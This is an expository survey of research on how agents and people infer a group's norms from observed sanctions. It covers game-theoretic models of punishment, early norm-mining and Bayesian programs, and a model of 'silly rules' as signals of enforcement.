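# Learning Social Norms from Publicly Observed Sanctions

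## Norms, sanctions and agents that learn from reward

A newcomer to a group can often work out its rules by seeing what people are rebuked for. Suppose a visitor wearing a hat walks into a university building and hears a stranger tell the student ahead to take his cap off. The visitor takes off the hat too, without having been told that the building is a memorial to the war dead, and a few weeks later may tell someone else to do the same. Since about 2010, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to build software agents that can join a group, infer its rules from the punishments they observe, follow those rules and help enforce them. The work borrows heavily from law, economics and the study of cultural evolution, where researchers had already asked why anyone bothers to punish.

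A social norm is a pattern of behavior that a group upholds by approving of some acts and sanctioning others. A sanction is an act, such as a scolding or a refusal to trade, by which one agent shows disapproval of another, usually leaving the other worse off. Compliance means avoiding the acts that the group sanctions, and enforcement means sanctioning others for them. The student's cap did not harm the stranger in the doorway, so the stranger's rebuke was third-party punishment, which is punishment by someone whom the violation did not harm. The rebuke also expressed more than a personal taste. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast define a norm as an evaluation that a community expects any representative member to share.

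Some norms need little enforcement. Once everyone else drives on the right, nobody wants to drive on the left. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014), in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish such conventions from "essential" norms, like the one against littering, where individual and group interests conflict. They also describe "open" communities, which don't tell visiting agents their norms, so the agents have to detect them. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, use the term "normative competence" for both finding out which rules a group enforces and then complying and enforcing accordingly.

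### What a sanction can teach, and to whom

A learner learns a norm most directly by being sanctioned itself. But it then bears the penalty, finds out only about acts it has already tried, and may not know which of them gave offense. A learner that sees someone else punished nearby avoids the penalty and can often see what the offender was doing. However, it learns only from the sanctions it sees, which may be a small fraction of the total in a large group.

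The remaining possibility is a record of every punishment in the group, open to everyone. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built their agents around such a record in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. A sanction is public if every agent in the group can observe it, including those who had no part in it. The researchers compare the record to gossip and to a database that all the cars on a road could read and write. A self-driving car arriving in a new city could use that database to look up what the local drivers honk at.

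A record of public sanctions can include restraint as well as punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues define a sanctioning opportunity as any moment when one agent could sanction another, whether or not it does. On the road, this means any time another driver is within earshot of the horn. A honk counts as disapproval and silence as approval, so a learner gets examples of both approved and disapproved behavior, which it needs to tell them apart. Treating silence as approval may be too generous, because a driver may keep quiet out of inattention, or because honking is a nuisance and somebody else will probably do it. Sarkar and colleagues raise the more basic concern that real sanctions may not be public, and that a learner who sees only a few of them will struggle to work out the rule.

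### The start-up problem and the free-rider problem

A small example shows what a group stands to gain from a norm. Six farmers need an irrigation channel, which they could dig on the east side of the village or on the west. Either channel takes four diggers. Digging costs a farmer 2, and a finished channel is worth 5 to each of the six, including those who stayed at home. If nobody is digging in the west, one farmer's choice looks like this:

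| Other farmers digging in the east | Payoff from joining them | Payoff from staying home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | 5 |

The top row shows the start-up problem, where nobody begins to cooperate because too few others are cooperating in the same way. Willingness alone does not solve it, because if three farmers dig in the east and three in the west, all six lose 2 and the village has no water. The bottom row shows the free-rider problem. The channel will get the four diggers it needs anyway, so a farmer does better by leaving the work to them. Vinitsky and colleagues take both terms from the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver.

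Laboratory experiments often isolate free riding. In a game that Sigmund (2007) describes, six players receive $10 each and choose whether to put it into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all six. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with $30. But each player gets back only $5 from their own $10, so they earn more by keeping it, whatever the others do.

Sanctions change these payoffs. If the farmers impose a loss of 3 on anyone who does not dig in the east, staying home in the bottom row yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than digging yields. Even in the top row, a farmer who expects the penalty would rather dig and lose 2 than stay home and lose 3. This works only if the farmers punish the same thing. If half of them penalize everyone who fails to dig in the east and the other half penalize everyone who fails to dig in the west, the penalties only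 add to the farmers' losses.

### A shared classification and many punishers

Hadfield and Weingast (2011) model how people might come to punish the same acts without police or a chance to confer, in *What is Law?*, which the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published in 2012. The model has two buyers, A and B, and one seller. Each buyer pays in advance every period, and the seller sometimes has a chance to save money by doing the job badly. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a period.

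Suppose the price is 10, proper delivery costs the seller 5.5, and the seller's discount factor is 0.9, meaning a coin next period is worth 0.9 of a coin today. Cheating one buyer saves 5.5. If only that buyer stays away, the seller loses a profit of 4.5 next period, worth 4.05 today, so cheating is profitable. The seller is deterred only if both buyers stay away, which raises the loss to 8.1 in today's coins.

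The buyers also disagree about what counts as cheating. One may regard a late delivery as a breach of contract while the other hardly notices it, and neither knows how the other sees it. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a public source of verdicts, a "common logic" that both buyers and the seller can consult. In the 2014 article they call the person or body that supplies it a classification institution. It might be a court, or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. They took the name from computer science, where a classifier is a function that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. The agents in later work by Vinitsky and colleagues have a learned classifier of approved and disapproved behavior.

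In the model, B gives up a period's trade over a wrong done to A out of self-interest. By joining the boycott, B shows the other two that the common logic suits B well enough for B to help enforce it. From then on, the seller expects a double boycott after any act that the common logic condemns, and so avoids those acts toward B as well.

The common logic need not match B's own judgment closely. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to each buyer and the seller has a chance to cheat any given buyer in one period out of five. Under Hadfield and Weingast's conditions, B gains by joining the boycott if at least about 7 percent of what B would call cheating counts as wrongful under the common logic. A has to start the boycott and sit out two periods without knowing whether B will follow, so A gains only if the share is about 31 percent or more, assuming B has a one-half chance of joining. If either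 buyer later fails to punish an offense, the other concludes that the common logic no longer serves that buyer and stops punishing too.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, verdicts have to be public and stable, and they have to protect everyone whose help the scheme needs to punish wrongdoers, but no one else. If there were a third buyer, a peasant whose boycott made no difference, the same reasoning would support a rule that condemned wrongs against the elite buyers and ignored wrongs against the peasant.

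### Who pays for the punishing

The model depends on both buyers being indispensable, because deterrence ends when either one shirks. In a larger group, one missing punisher may make no difference, which tempts people to leave punishing to others. In the earlier village example, with five farmers digging and one at home, suppose that taking part in the punishment reduces a digger's payoff from 3 to 2. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, use the term "second-order free riders" for people who do their share of the work but none of the punishing. If people imitate whoever is doing best, the number of punishers falls, and then the number of diggers does too. Punishing second-order free riders also lowers the punisher's payoff, so the same problem recurs at the next level.

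One solution is to let the levels continue without end, so that people also punish those who do not punish the non-punishers. Henrich and Boyd attribute this solution to Robert Boyd's earlier work with Peter Richerson, among others. The "anything else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, is its more unsettling point. Once everyone punishes both the people who fail to do something and the people who let them off, doing it is each person's best choice, whatever it is, provided that being punished is worse than complying. The farmers would keep digging a channel that carried no water, because each would lose 2 by digging and 3 by staying home.

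Real groups enforce some norms that do little good or even cause harm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of norms of sexual purity, which lead people in some cultures to punish transgressors. A newcomer therefore has to learn a group's norms by observing what people punish, because it cannot deduce them from what would be good for the group. It also cannot assume that an enforced rule is useful, since some rules may be "silly", in the sense that breaking them harms nobody directly.

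Henrich and Boyd found the idea of endless levels of punishment cogent but unrealistic, "like a mathematical trick", and replaced it with a finite number of levels and a weak tendency to conform. People in their model mostly copy whoever is doing well, and to a small extent whatever is common. Without punishment, conformity would need more than half the weight in people's learning to keep them cooperating. Henrich and Boyd consider this extremely unlikely, because no new practice could ever spread in such a society.

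Punishment is far easier to sustain. Where nearly everyone cooperates and punishers are ready to punish those who do not, offenses happen only by mistake. A punisher then seldom has to punish and gets almost the same payoff as a second-order free rider, so a slight tendency to copy the common behavior closes the gap. The weight on conformity must be roughly eφ/ρ, where e is the rate of mistakes, φ is the payoff a punisher loses by punishing someone, and ρ is the payoff the punished person loses. If the mistake rate is 0.01 and the punished person loses twice as much as the punisher, the required weight is 0.005. Each further level of punishment multiplies this weight by Ne, where N is the size of the group. In a group of 20, Ne is 0.2, so a weight of 0.001 is enough at the next level. Once punishment is stable at the top level, it makes punishing advantageous at the level below, and so on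 down to cooperation.

The argument works only if mistakes are rarer than one in N. In a group of 200 with the same error rate, Ne is 2, and the requirement grows with each level instead of shrinking. Conformity also doesn't favor good norms. Cooperators and defectors both receive the group's benefit from cooperation, so it cancels out when Henrich and Boyd compare their payoffs, and a population in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable. Henrich and Boyd explain why useful norms should be common by competition between groups, with people copying their more prosperous neighbors.

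### Learning from reward in company

Many agents built to learn norms use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such an agent has a policy, a function that takes what the agent has observed and gives a probability to each available action. After each action the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor like the seller's.

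The hard part of learning from reward is often credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. If an agent takes forbidden fruit at step 10 and is penalized at step 40, it has to consider thirty other actions as possible causes.

Learning is harder when there are other agents. The usual formal setting is a partially observed Markov game. At each step, every player sees only part of the world's state. All the players act, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions. Each player then receives its own reward. Since all the players are learning at once, an action that earned a reward earlier may not earn one later, because the others have changed their behavior. Early in training, everyone acts more or less at random, so punishments are also more or less random.

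Vinitsky and colleagues add sanctions to this game. An agent can fire a "zapping" beam that hurts any agent it hits, so a sanctioning opportunity exists whenever another agent is within range. After every step, all agents receive a list of the opportunities that arose, including what each potential punisher saw and whether it fired. These observations can be enough to identify an offense that nobody witnessed, just as chocolate on a child's face can show that the child has been at the cookie jar. Rewards stay private, partly because a company may not want to disclose its agents' goals and partly because human drivers could not broadcast theirs.

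Even with a public record of sanctions, an agent that maximizes only its own reward has little reason to become a third-party punisher, because firing at an offender who has done it no harm takes time and brings no reward. Sarkar and colleagues note that designers must supply the incentive, either through some private benefit, such as removing a competitor, or by rewarding particular sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues design their agents with a motive to punish in accord with the group, which plays part of the role that conformity plays in Henrich and Boyd's model.

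Researchers often test how agents behave in groups using Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021. The games take place in small two-dimensional worlds, and several are commons, where agents share a resource that they can exhaust or neglect. A typical test places trained agents among others they have never met, because a policy that works with familiar partners may fail with strangers. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, so compliance and enforcement affect it only by changing that reward. An agent can therefore do well in some of the games without having learned a norm.

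## Early programs that inferred norms from sanction signals, 2010 to 2016

Some of the first agents built to discover a group's unstated norms kept a log of what other agents did and searched it for actions that tended to come before a punishment, rather than learning from reward. Much of this work came from the University of Otago in New Zealand. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) placed their agents in a simulated park where agents could move, eat or litter, and a few shouted at anyone who littered.

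### Searching a log for what comes before a sanction

A newcomer to the park works out the rule in five steps:

1. It logs every action it sees, with the time and the agent responsible, and keeps roughly the last 20 time steps.
2. It watches for actions that it already knows to be sanctions, such as a yell or an angry shake of the head.
3. For each sanction, it extracts the last few things that the sanctioned agent did beforehand, say three.
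4. It counts how many of these extracts contain each action, and each ordered run of actions, and keeps whatever reaches a chosen threshold, such as half.
5. It treats whatever is left as candidate norms and asks a nearby agent whether the group really forbids them.

The counting step is a form of association rule mining, which shops use to find products that are often bought together, such as diapers and beer. The program counts runs of actions as well as single actions because a group may forbid a combination while allowing each action on its own. For example, an auction house might let a bidder win three items of one kind but not bid for a fourth.

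Savarimuthu and colleagues give an example with ten sanctions. Grouped by what came before them, they look like this:

| Last three actions before the sanction | Number of sanctions |
|---|---|
| eat, litter, eat | 3 |
| eat, litter, move | 2 |
| move, eat, litter | 2 |
| litter, eat, litter | 2 |
| eat, eat, litter | 1 |

Littering and eating each appear in all ten extracts and moving appears in four, so a threshold of 50 percent removes moving. Among the pairs, "eat, then litter" appears in all ten and "litter, then eat" in five, so both stay. No run of three appears more than three times, so none stays. The newcomer then has four candidates, and raising the threshold to 100 percent removes only "litter, then eat".

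The program cannot tell littering from eating, which nobody in this park minds. The litterers had all been eating, so both behaviors precede every sanction and no threshold can separate them. The program makes the two harder to distinguish because it uses only what happened before sanctions. If it also counted meals that drew no sanction, eating would soon look harmless. The record of sanctioning opportunities that Vinitsky and colleagues later used includes cases in which no sanction followed.

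The newcomer therefore relies heavily on the last step, which is to ask about the norms it suspects. It asks whether the group forbids eating, hears that it doesn't, and then asks about littering. Savarimuthu and colleagues advise against asking for all the rules on arrival because the list might be long and mostly irrelevant, and a stranger might lie. Asking only about a few suspected norms limits the harm a liar can do but doesn't prevent it. A newcomer could also drop some litter and see what happens, but the researchers leave that for future work.

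Agents also identified a norm much faster when they could ask more of the other agents about it. In one simulation of 100 agents, 46 littered and four punished littering. All the agents had identified the norm by iteration 91 when they could check a candidate norm only with a punisher, and by iteration 7 when they could check with any agent that already knew the norm.

Other simulations divided a park into four societies and let the punishers wander between them. In one society, the last punisher left at about iteration 463, and by iteration 560 no agent there still held a norm. Some agents that knew the norms had moved away, and others had rechecked their logs, found no recent sanctions and deleted the norms. Deleting a norm is sensible if enforcement has stopped, but sanctions also stop when everyone obeys. An agent that deletes a norm then may have to relearn it by being punished.

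### Sanctions for leaving something out

An obligation is harder to detect than a prohibition because the offense is an action that never took place. Suppose a diner orders, eats, pays and leaves, and the waiter scolds him for not tipping. The log contains only permitted actions, so a program that counts what comes before sanctions will propose that the restaurant forbids paying. The program also can't list everything the diner failed to do, because the list would be endless.

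In 2010, the Otago group published a solution that compares the diners who were scolded with those who weren't. Suppose the log covers ten diners, and the four who were scolded had all paid and then left. The program searches the other six visits for the same pattern, "pay, then leave", allowing for extra actions in between. It finds the pattern in only two of them, because the other four diners are still at their tables. In both, the diner tipped between paying and leaving, so the program takes tipping as the candidate obligation.

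A program can infer norms from sanctions only if it considers enough of the actions that came before them. In a simulated restaurant, an agent that considered only the last action before each sanction singled out the tipping norm in 5 percent of its attempts, compared with 85 percent for an agent that considered the last five.

Savarimuthu and colleagues advise looking for obligations before prohibitions, since otherwise the innocent actions that precede an omission will be wrongly identified as prohibited.

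### Learning from agents that obey

Both methods need frequent violations, because a society where nearly everyone complies produces few sanctions to record. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) therefore looks at what compliant agents avoid.

The observer knows the plans that agents in the society can choose from. When it sees someone travel from Aberdeen to Paris, it infers the traveler's goal and generates the other routes that would have reached it. If some of those routes pass through London and no traveler takes them, the observer lists "do not pass through London" as a possible prohibition. If every traveler makes a particular stop, making that stop may be obligatory.

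People also avoid places for reasons unrelated to norms, such as a road full of potholes. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that the observer already knows about the potholes. A more serious weakness of the basic method is that it treats any action it has observed as permitted, so if one traveler breaks the rule against changing planes in London, the method permanently removes that prohibition from its list. Oren and Meneguzzi describe an extension that tolerates violations, but according to later work involving both of them, it needs too much memory to be practical in a domain of any reasonable size.

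### Weighing both kinds of evidence

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, describes a program that infers norms from both sanctions and the routes agents choose. The agents travel between points on a graph, which is like a map of footpaths. The program starts with every norm it can express in a small formal language, such as "never visit this point" or "after this point, go directly to that one".

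For each candidate, the program keeps the odds of that norm against the hypothesis that the society has no norms. Odds of 2 mean that the norm is twice as likely. Comparing each candidate with the same rival avoids a difficulty with overlapping norms. Where a path forks, for instance, a ban on going left and a duty to go right come to the same thing, so the candidates are not separate possibilities whose probabilities add up to one. After each journey, the program updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

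new odds = old odds × P(sanctions | norm) / P(sanctions | no norms) × P(route | norm) / P(route | no norms)

Suppose the candidate norm is "never cross the lawn". Walkers have four equally good routes to the park gate, one of which crosses the lawn. They disregard norms 30 percent of the time, and when they do, they pick one of the four routes at random. The observer sees someone cross the lawn and hears a shout.

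Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice a violation with probability 0.99 and, if they notice it, sanction it with probability 0.99. They also assume a 0.01 chance at every step that one agent punishes another for private reasons. If a norm exists and an agent violates it, the probability of a sanction, such as a shout, is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If there are no norms, the probability is 0.01. Observing the sanction therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists, relative to there being no norms, by about 98.

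The walker's route, however, is evidence against the norm. If the norm exists, only the 30% of walkers who disregard it would consider crossing the lawn, and a quarter of those do, so the probability of this route is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. Without norms, the probability is 0.25, so the route multiplies the odds by 0.075 / 0.25 = 0.3. Cranefield and colleagues start every norm at odds of 0.5, so the new odds are 0.5 × 98 × 0.3, or about 14.7.

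| What the observer sees | Factor from sanctions | Factor from route | Odds after one journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker crosses the lawn, someone shouts | 98 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Walker crosses the lawn, nobody reacts | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Walker avoids the lawn, nobody reacts | 1 | 1.23 | 0.62 |

Oren and Meneguzzi rely on the kind of evidence in the bottom row. Each such journey is weak evidence, but together about sixteen of them provide as much evidence as one crossing with a shout.

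A sanction's value as evidence depends heavily on how law-abiding the society is. In most of their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set the rate of disregard at 1 percent. The route factor for a crossing is then 0.01, which almost exactly cancels the factor of 98 from the shout. At that rate, a violation of a real norm is about as surprising as a stray punishment would be if there were no norms, so seeing a crossing and a shout together gives almost no evidence of whether the norm exists.

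To compare the three approaches, the researchers generated journeys across a random graph of 35 points and had each program infer norms from them. They then measured precision, the percentage of the program's own plans that complied with the true norms, and recall, the percentage of permitted plans that the program recognized as permitted. After 20 journeys, the average results (precision / recall) were:

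| Violation rate | Bayesian | Mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older programs failed because they inferred too many restrictions and ruled out acceptable plans. But the comparison probably favors the Bayesian program. The true norms came from its own formal language, which Cranefield and colleagues concede may not suit the other methods. They also do not mention any neighbors that the mining program could query in the test, and without neighbors it cannot establish that a harmless action like eating is allowed.

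Even the Bayesian program broke a norm in more than a third of its plans. It did better when there were few violations. In a short 2015 paper with the same title, Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues report that under this condition, at least 70 percent of its behavior complied when there were many norms, and up to 99 percent when there were few norms.

It is less clear how much the sanctions themselves contributed. The 2016 paper describes an experiment with 30 percent violations in which sanctions raised precision and lowered recall, yet it concludes that they substantially improved recall.

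### What the programs took for granted

All these programs took named events as input. An entry in the park log might read "at time 2, agent A litters", so the program did not have to recognize from what it observed that someone had dropped a wrapper, or distinguish this from putting down a bag. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built in 2021 do not use such labels, because they train a neural classifier on raw images.

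The programs that used sanctions could already recognize them. Savarimuthu and colleagues admit that recognizing a sanction is difficult and assume that another module does it. Researchers still make this assumption. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can pick up unfamiliar norms, marks each offender with a red X.

Both programs rely on sanctions coming soon after the offense. The mining program cannot connect a speeding ticket with an offense two days earlier, because the offense has dropped out of its log. The Bayesian program models any sanction as coming immediately after the move that broke the norm.

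The early programs learned little or nothing about how to act on a norm. The Bayesian agent started with a ready-made set of plans and complied by discarding those that broke its highest-ranked norms. Researchers returned to Bayesian inference in 2024, with agents that plan around the rules they infer.

Savarimuthu and colleagues mostly do not address what an agent does with a norm after inferring it. In one experiment, agents could choose between a society with punishers and one without. The litterers gathered in the society without punishers and the other agents in the one with them, and this separation happened about 100 iterations sooner when agents could infer the norm. The punishers in these simulations started out with the norm they enforced, and the researchers left the question of how an agent might learn what to punish for later work.

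## Silly rules as evidence that a group enforces its rules, 2018

The programs of the early 2010s used a sanction as evidence of what a particular rule forbids. A sanction can also be evidence of how willing the group is to enforce its rules in general. If people in an office still rebuke a colleague for a rude email, they may also be willing to confront someone who breaks a confidence. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield built a mathematical model of this inference in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They argue that rules with no direct use can help a group's members judge whether anyone is still enforcing the useful ones. They took the word "legible" from robotics, where it describes behavior whose intent an onlooker can easily read.

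### The Awá arrows

The paper's main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each man makes his arrows 1.4 to 1.7 meters long, to suit his height, and uses only dark feathers. He smokes every part over a grill, including the feathers, and then keeps the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They shot most of their game with a shotgun.

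Smoking an arrow's shaft may make it harder and straighter, but smoking the feathers seems to do nothing for the arrow. A robot that learned arrow-making by watching the Awá might sensibly skip smoking the feathers, and so break a rule. One Awá man makes arrows 2.3 meters long with brightly colored feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who keeps apart from village life. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this treatment as better evidence of a rule than the fact that the practice is useless.

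The ethnographers who did the fieldwork explained the arrows differently. In *Ontology of the self and material culture*, Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010) concluded that neither function nor symbolism alone explains the arrows, and that making them is closely connected to the men's sense of self. The Awá case illustrates an enforced rule that is useless, but it is not evidence that the Awá use their arrows to gauge how well the group enforces its other rules.

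Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one agent's obeying it directly benefits another agent. A speed limit is important because other drivers are safer when someone keeps to it. A rule is silly if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, though the people who follow it may care about it a great deal. Someone who ignores a dress code may cause offense and be punished, but wearing the wrong shoes or leaving one's head bare does onlookers no material harm.

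*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader definition, in which a rule is important if it directly affects welfare. This includes a ban on poisonous food, which mainly protects the eater. Under either definition, the same rule can change from silly to important. In a September 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield pointed out that a year earlier she would have broken a rule by wearing a mask in public.

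According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an artificial agent that doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones can go wrong in two ways. It may expect dress codes and speeding rules to vary equally from place to place, although important rules usually vary only for a reason, while silly ones can vary arbitrarily. It may also give equal weight to every rule it sees people enforce. That works as long as it can obey all of them, but when it can't, it should compromise on the silly ones first.

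### A group whose members can leave

Hadfield gave an everyday version of the argument on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018). In some workplaces, people criticize or shun a colleague who leaves courtesies like "best regards" out of work emails, even though these phrases seem to convey nothing. A new employee can watch what happens to rule-breakers in these low-stakes exchanges before deciding whether to stay for high-stakes ones, where it matters that people keep their promises.

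The formal model adapts Hadfield and Weingast's account of buyers who boycott a cheating seller. Some members of the group are punishers, who punish every violation they witness, and the rest never punish. Nobody knows the share of punishers, θ. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group. A member that leaves receives 0 from then on.
2. Those who stay form random pairs. Chance selects the rule that governs each pair's interaction, which is silly with probability d and important otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call d the density of silly rules.
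3. Each punisher pays a small cost, c, to signal that it will punish a violation. The others see the signal.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider, the "scofflaw", obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not.
6. Under an important rule, the victim gains R if the scofflaw obeys and loses R if the scofflaw does not. Under a silly rule, the victim receives 0 either way.

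Punishment never occurs, because the signal alone deters the scofflaw. Members learn about enforcement from the signals, and they learn just as much from an interaction under a silly rule as from one under an important rule.

The payoff formulas contradict the prose on the cost of signaling. In the prose, a punisher loses c and a non-punisher loses nothing. The formula for the bystander's payoff is (2t − 1)c, where t is 1 for a punisher and 0 for a non-punisher, so the punisher gains c and the non-punisher loses c. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) reworked the formulas for the conference version of the paper, but the signs still conflict with the prose. The prose fits the rest of their argument, so the calculations below follow it and subtract c from each punisher's payoff in every interaction.

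Members estimate θ with a beta prior, which works like a running tally of the punishers and non-punishers met so far. With a tally of α punishers and β non-punishers, a member estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as α / (α + β). The starting tally represents earlier experience, and its values need not be whole numbers. A member that starts with 30 and 20 estimates the chance at 0.6, and so does one that starts with 1.2 and 0.8. But after meeting a single non-punisher, the first lowers its estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59, while the second lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4.

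Ignoring the cost of signaling, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers, because the victim of an important interaction receives (2θ − 1)R on average. A member with a pessimistic estimate may still stay for a while to learn more, since it can leave later. Once it leaves, it learns nothing new, so it never has a reason to return.

### Adding silly rules without removing important ones

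Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add silly interactions without removing any important ones. If silly interactions replaced important ones, a group with many silly rules would have less at stake than a group with few, and we would learn little about information by comparing the two. At a density of 0.9, members interact ten times as often as they would with no silly rules, and on average one interaction in ten is important. Since more interactions happen in the same amount of time, members should discount less from one interaction to the next.

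The right discount factor follows from a short calculation. Let E be the average payoff of an important interaction. If every interaction is important and the discount factor is γ, the discounted total is

E(1 + γ + γ² + …) = E / (1 − γ)

With silly rules, each interaction is important only with probability 1 − d. If the new discount factor is γ_d, the important interactions are worth

(1 − d)E / (1 − γ_d)

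The two totals are equal if 1 − γ_d = (1 − d)(1 − γ), which gives

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.9, γ_d is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99. The important interactions are then worth 0.1E / 0.01, or 10E, the same as without silly rules.

### What free signals are worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the benefit of silly rules by the value of perfect information, which is how much better a member would do on average if it knew θ. Suppose that R is 1, γ is 0.9, signaling is free, and a member thinks that θ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. It will be the victim half the time, so an important interaction brings it 0.1 on average if θ is 0.6 and −0.1 if θ is 0.4. Over the long run, staying is worth 1 or −1. A member that knew θ would stay if it was 0.6 and leave if it was 0.4, for an average of 0.5. A member that had to choose immediately and permanently would average 0, so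 perfect information would be worth 0.5 to it. A member that can learn as it goes averages between 0 and 0.5, because it risks some losses while it learns.

If signaling is free, the value of perfect information goes to zero as the density d approaches 1. The proof considers a member that stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions, estimates θ from what it has seen, and then makes a permanent decision about whether to leave. At a density of 0.99, it stays for 10 interactions, of which an average of 0.1 are important. At a density of 0.9999, it stays for 100 interactions, of which an average of 0.01 are important. As the density rises, the member therefore observes more while risking fewer losses. It also loses almost nothing by waiting, because γ_d is so close to 1. In the limit, it learns θ without risking any loss. The optimal strategy does at least as well as this one, so the value of perfect information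 falls to zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that when signals are free, members are better off with more silly rules. Their proof covers only densities close to 1, so it does not show that every additional silly rule helps, although it is hard to see how free information could hurt a member that knows how to use it.

### What costly signals do

Once signaling has a cost, a punisher pays it in silly interactions too. There are 1/(1 − d) interactions for each important one, so the cost per important interaction is c/(1 − d):

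| Density of silly rules | Interactions per important one | Cost if c = 0.02 | Cost if c = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

A cost of 0.40 is large compared with the average value of an important interaction. The victim gains or loses 1, but gains and losses largely cancel out. If 60 percent of the members are punishers, an important interaction is worth only 0.1 on average to a member, who is the bystander half of the time. At c = 0.02, a punisher that knew this would have a net loss on average at any density above 0.8. At c = 0.0005, it would still have a clear net gain at a density of 0.95.

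Silly rules burden only the punishers, so very burdensome ones drive punishers out first. In a group of 60 punishers and 40 non-punishers, if 21 punishers left, the remaining 39 would be a minority, and everyone would then be better off leaving. The members in the model don't anticipate this, because they treat the share of punishers as constant.

### Simulated shocks

To see how groups fare in between these extremes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting and R set to 1. They counted a group as surviving if at least two members remained. They measured time in timesteps of 1/(1 − d) interactions, so that a member had one important interaction per timestep on average, whatever the density. They compared three situations:

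| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting tally | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 0.6 | 30 : 20 | More groups shrink or collapse, especially if signaling is expensive |
| False alarm | 0.6 | 1.2 : 0.8 | More groups survive, if signaling is cheap |
| Real decline | 0.4 | 1.2 : 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signaling is cheap |

In the settled group, members already had a good idea of θ, so they learned little from silly rules, which only added costs. At c = 0.02, the groups with the highest densities of silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the lowest kept their size. At lower costs, groups with more silly rules began to survive too.

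In the false alarm, the members' estimate of θ stayed at the correct value of 0.6, but they lost confidence in it, so they could leave a group that was worth staying in after a run of bad luck. When signaling was only a small burden, about 75 percent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members before they stabilized. Silly rules reduced these losses but did not prevent them, since even the dense groups needlessly lost about half of their members.

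In the real decline, the members were right to leave, because important interactions now left them worse off on average. At c = 0.0005, most of the dense groups collapsed within a few timesteps, while the sparser ones took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this faster collapse adaptability, since members who stay in a failing group keep losing.

Silly rules help in both cases because they give members more observations per timestep. Suppose a member thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. Each punisher it meets multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each non-punisher divides them by 1.5. After it meets 40 punishers and 60 non-punishers, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 that θ is 0.4. Those 100 meetings take 100 timesteps in a group without silly rules, and a member loses 10 on average in that time. At a density of 0.9, they take 10 timesteps, and the member loses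 only 1, plus at most 0.05 for signaling.

### How far the argument carries over to real groups

The inference from silly rules to important ones depends on the same people enforcing both, as they always do in the model. In a real office, someone who readily corrects a colleague's email manners may keep quiet about a manager's fraud, because speaking up about fraud is far riskier. If willingness to enforce silly rules is only weakly related to willingness to enforce important ones, observing more silly rules will only make members more confident in a poor estimate.

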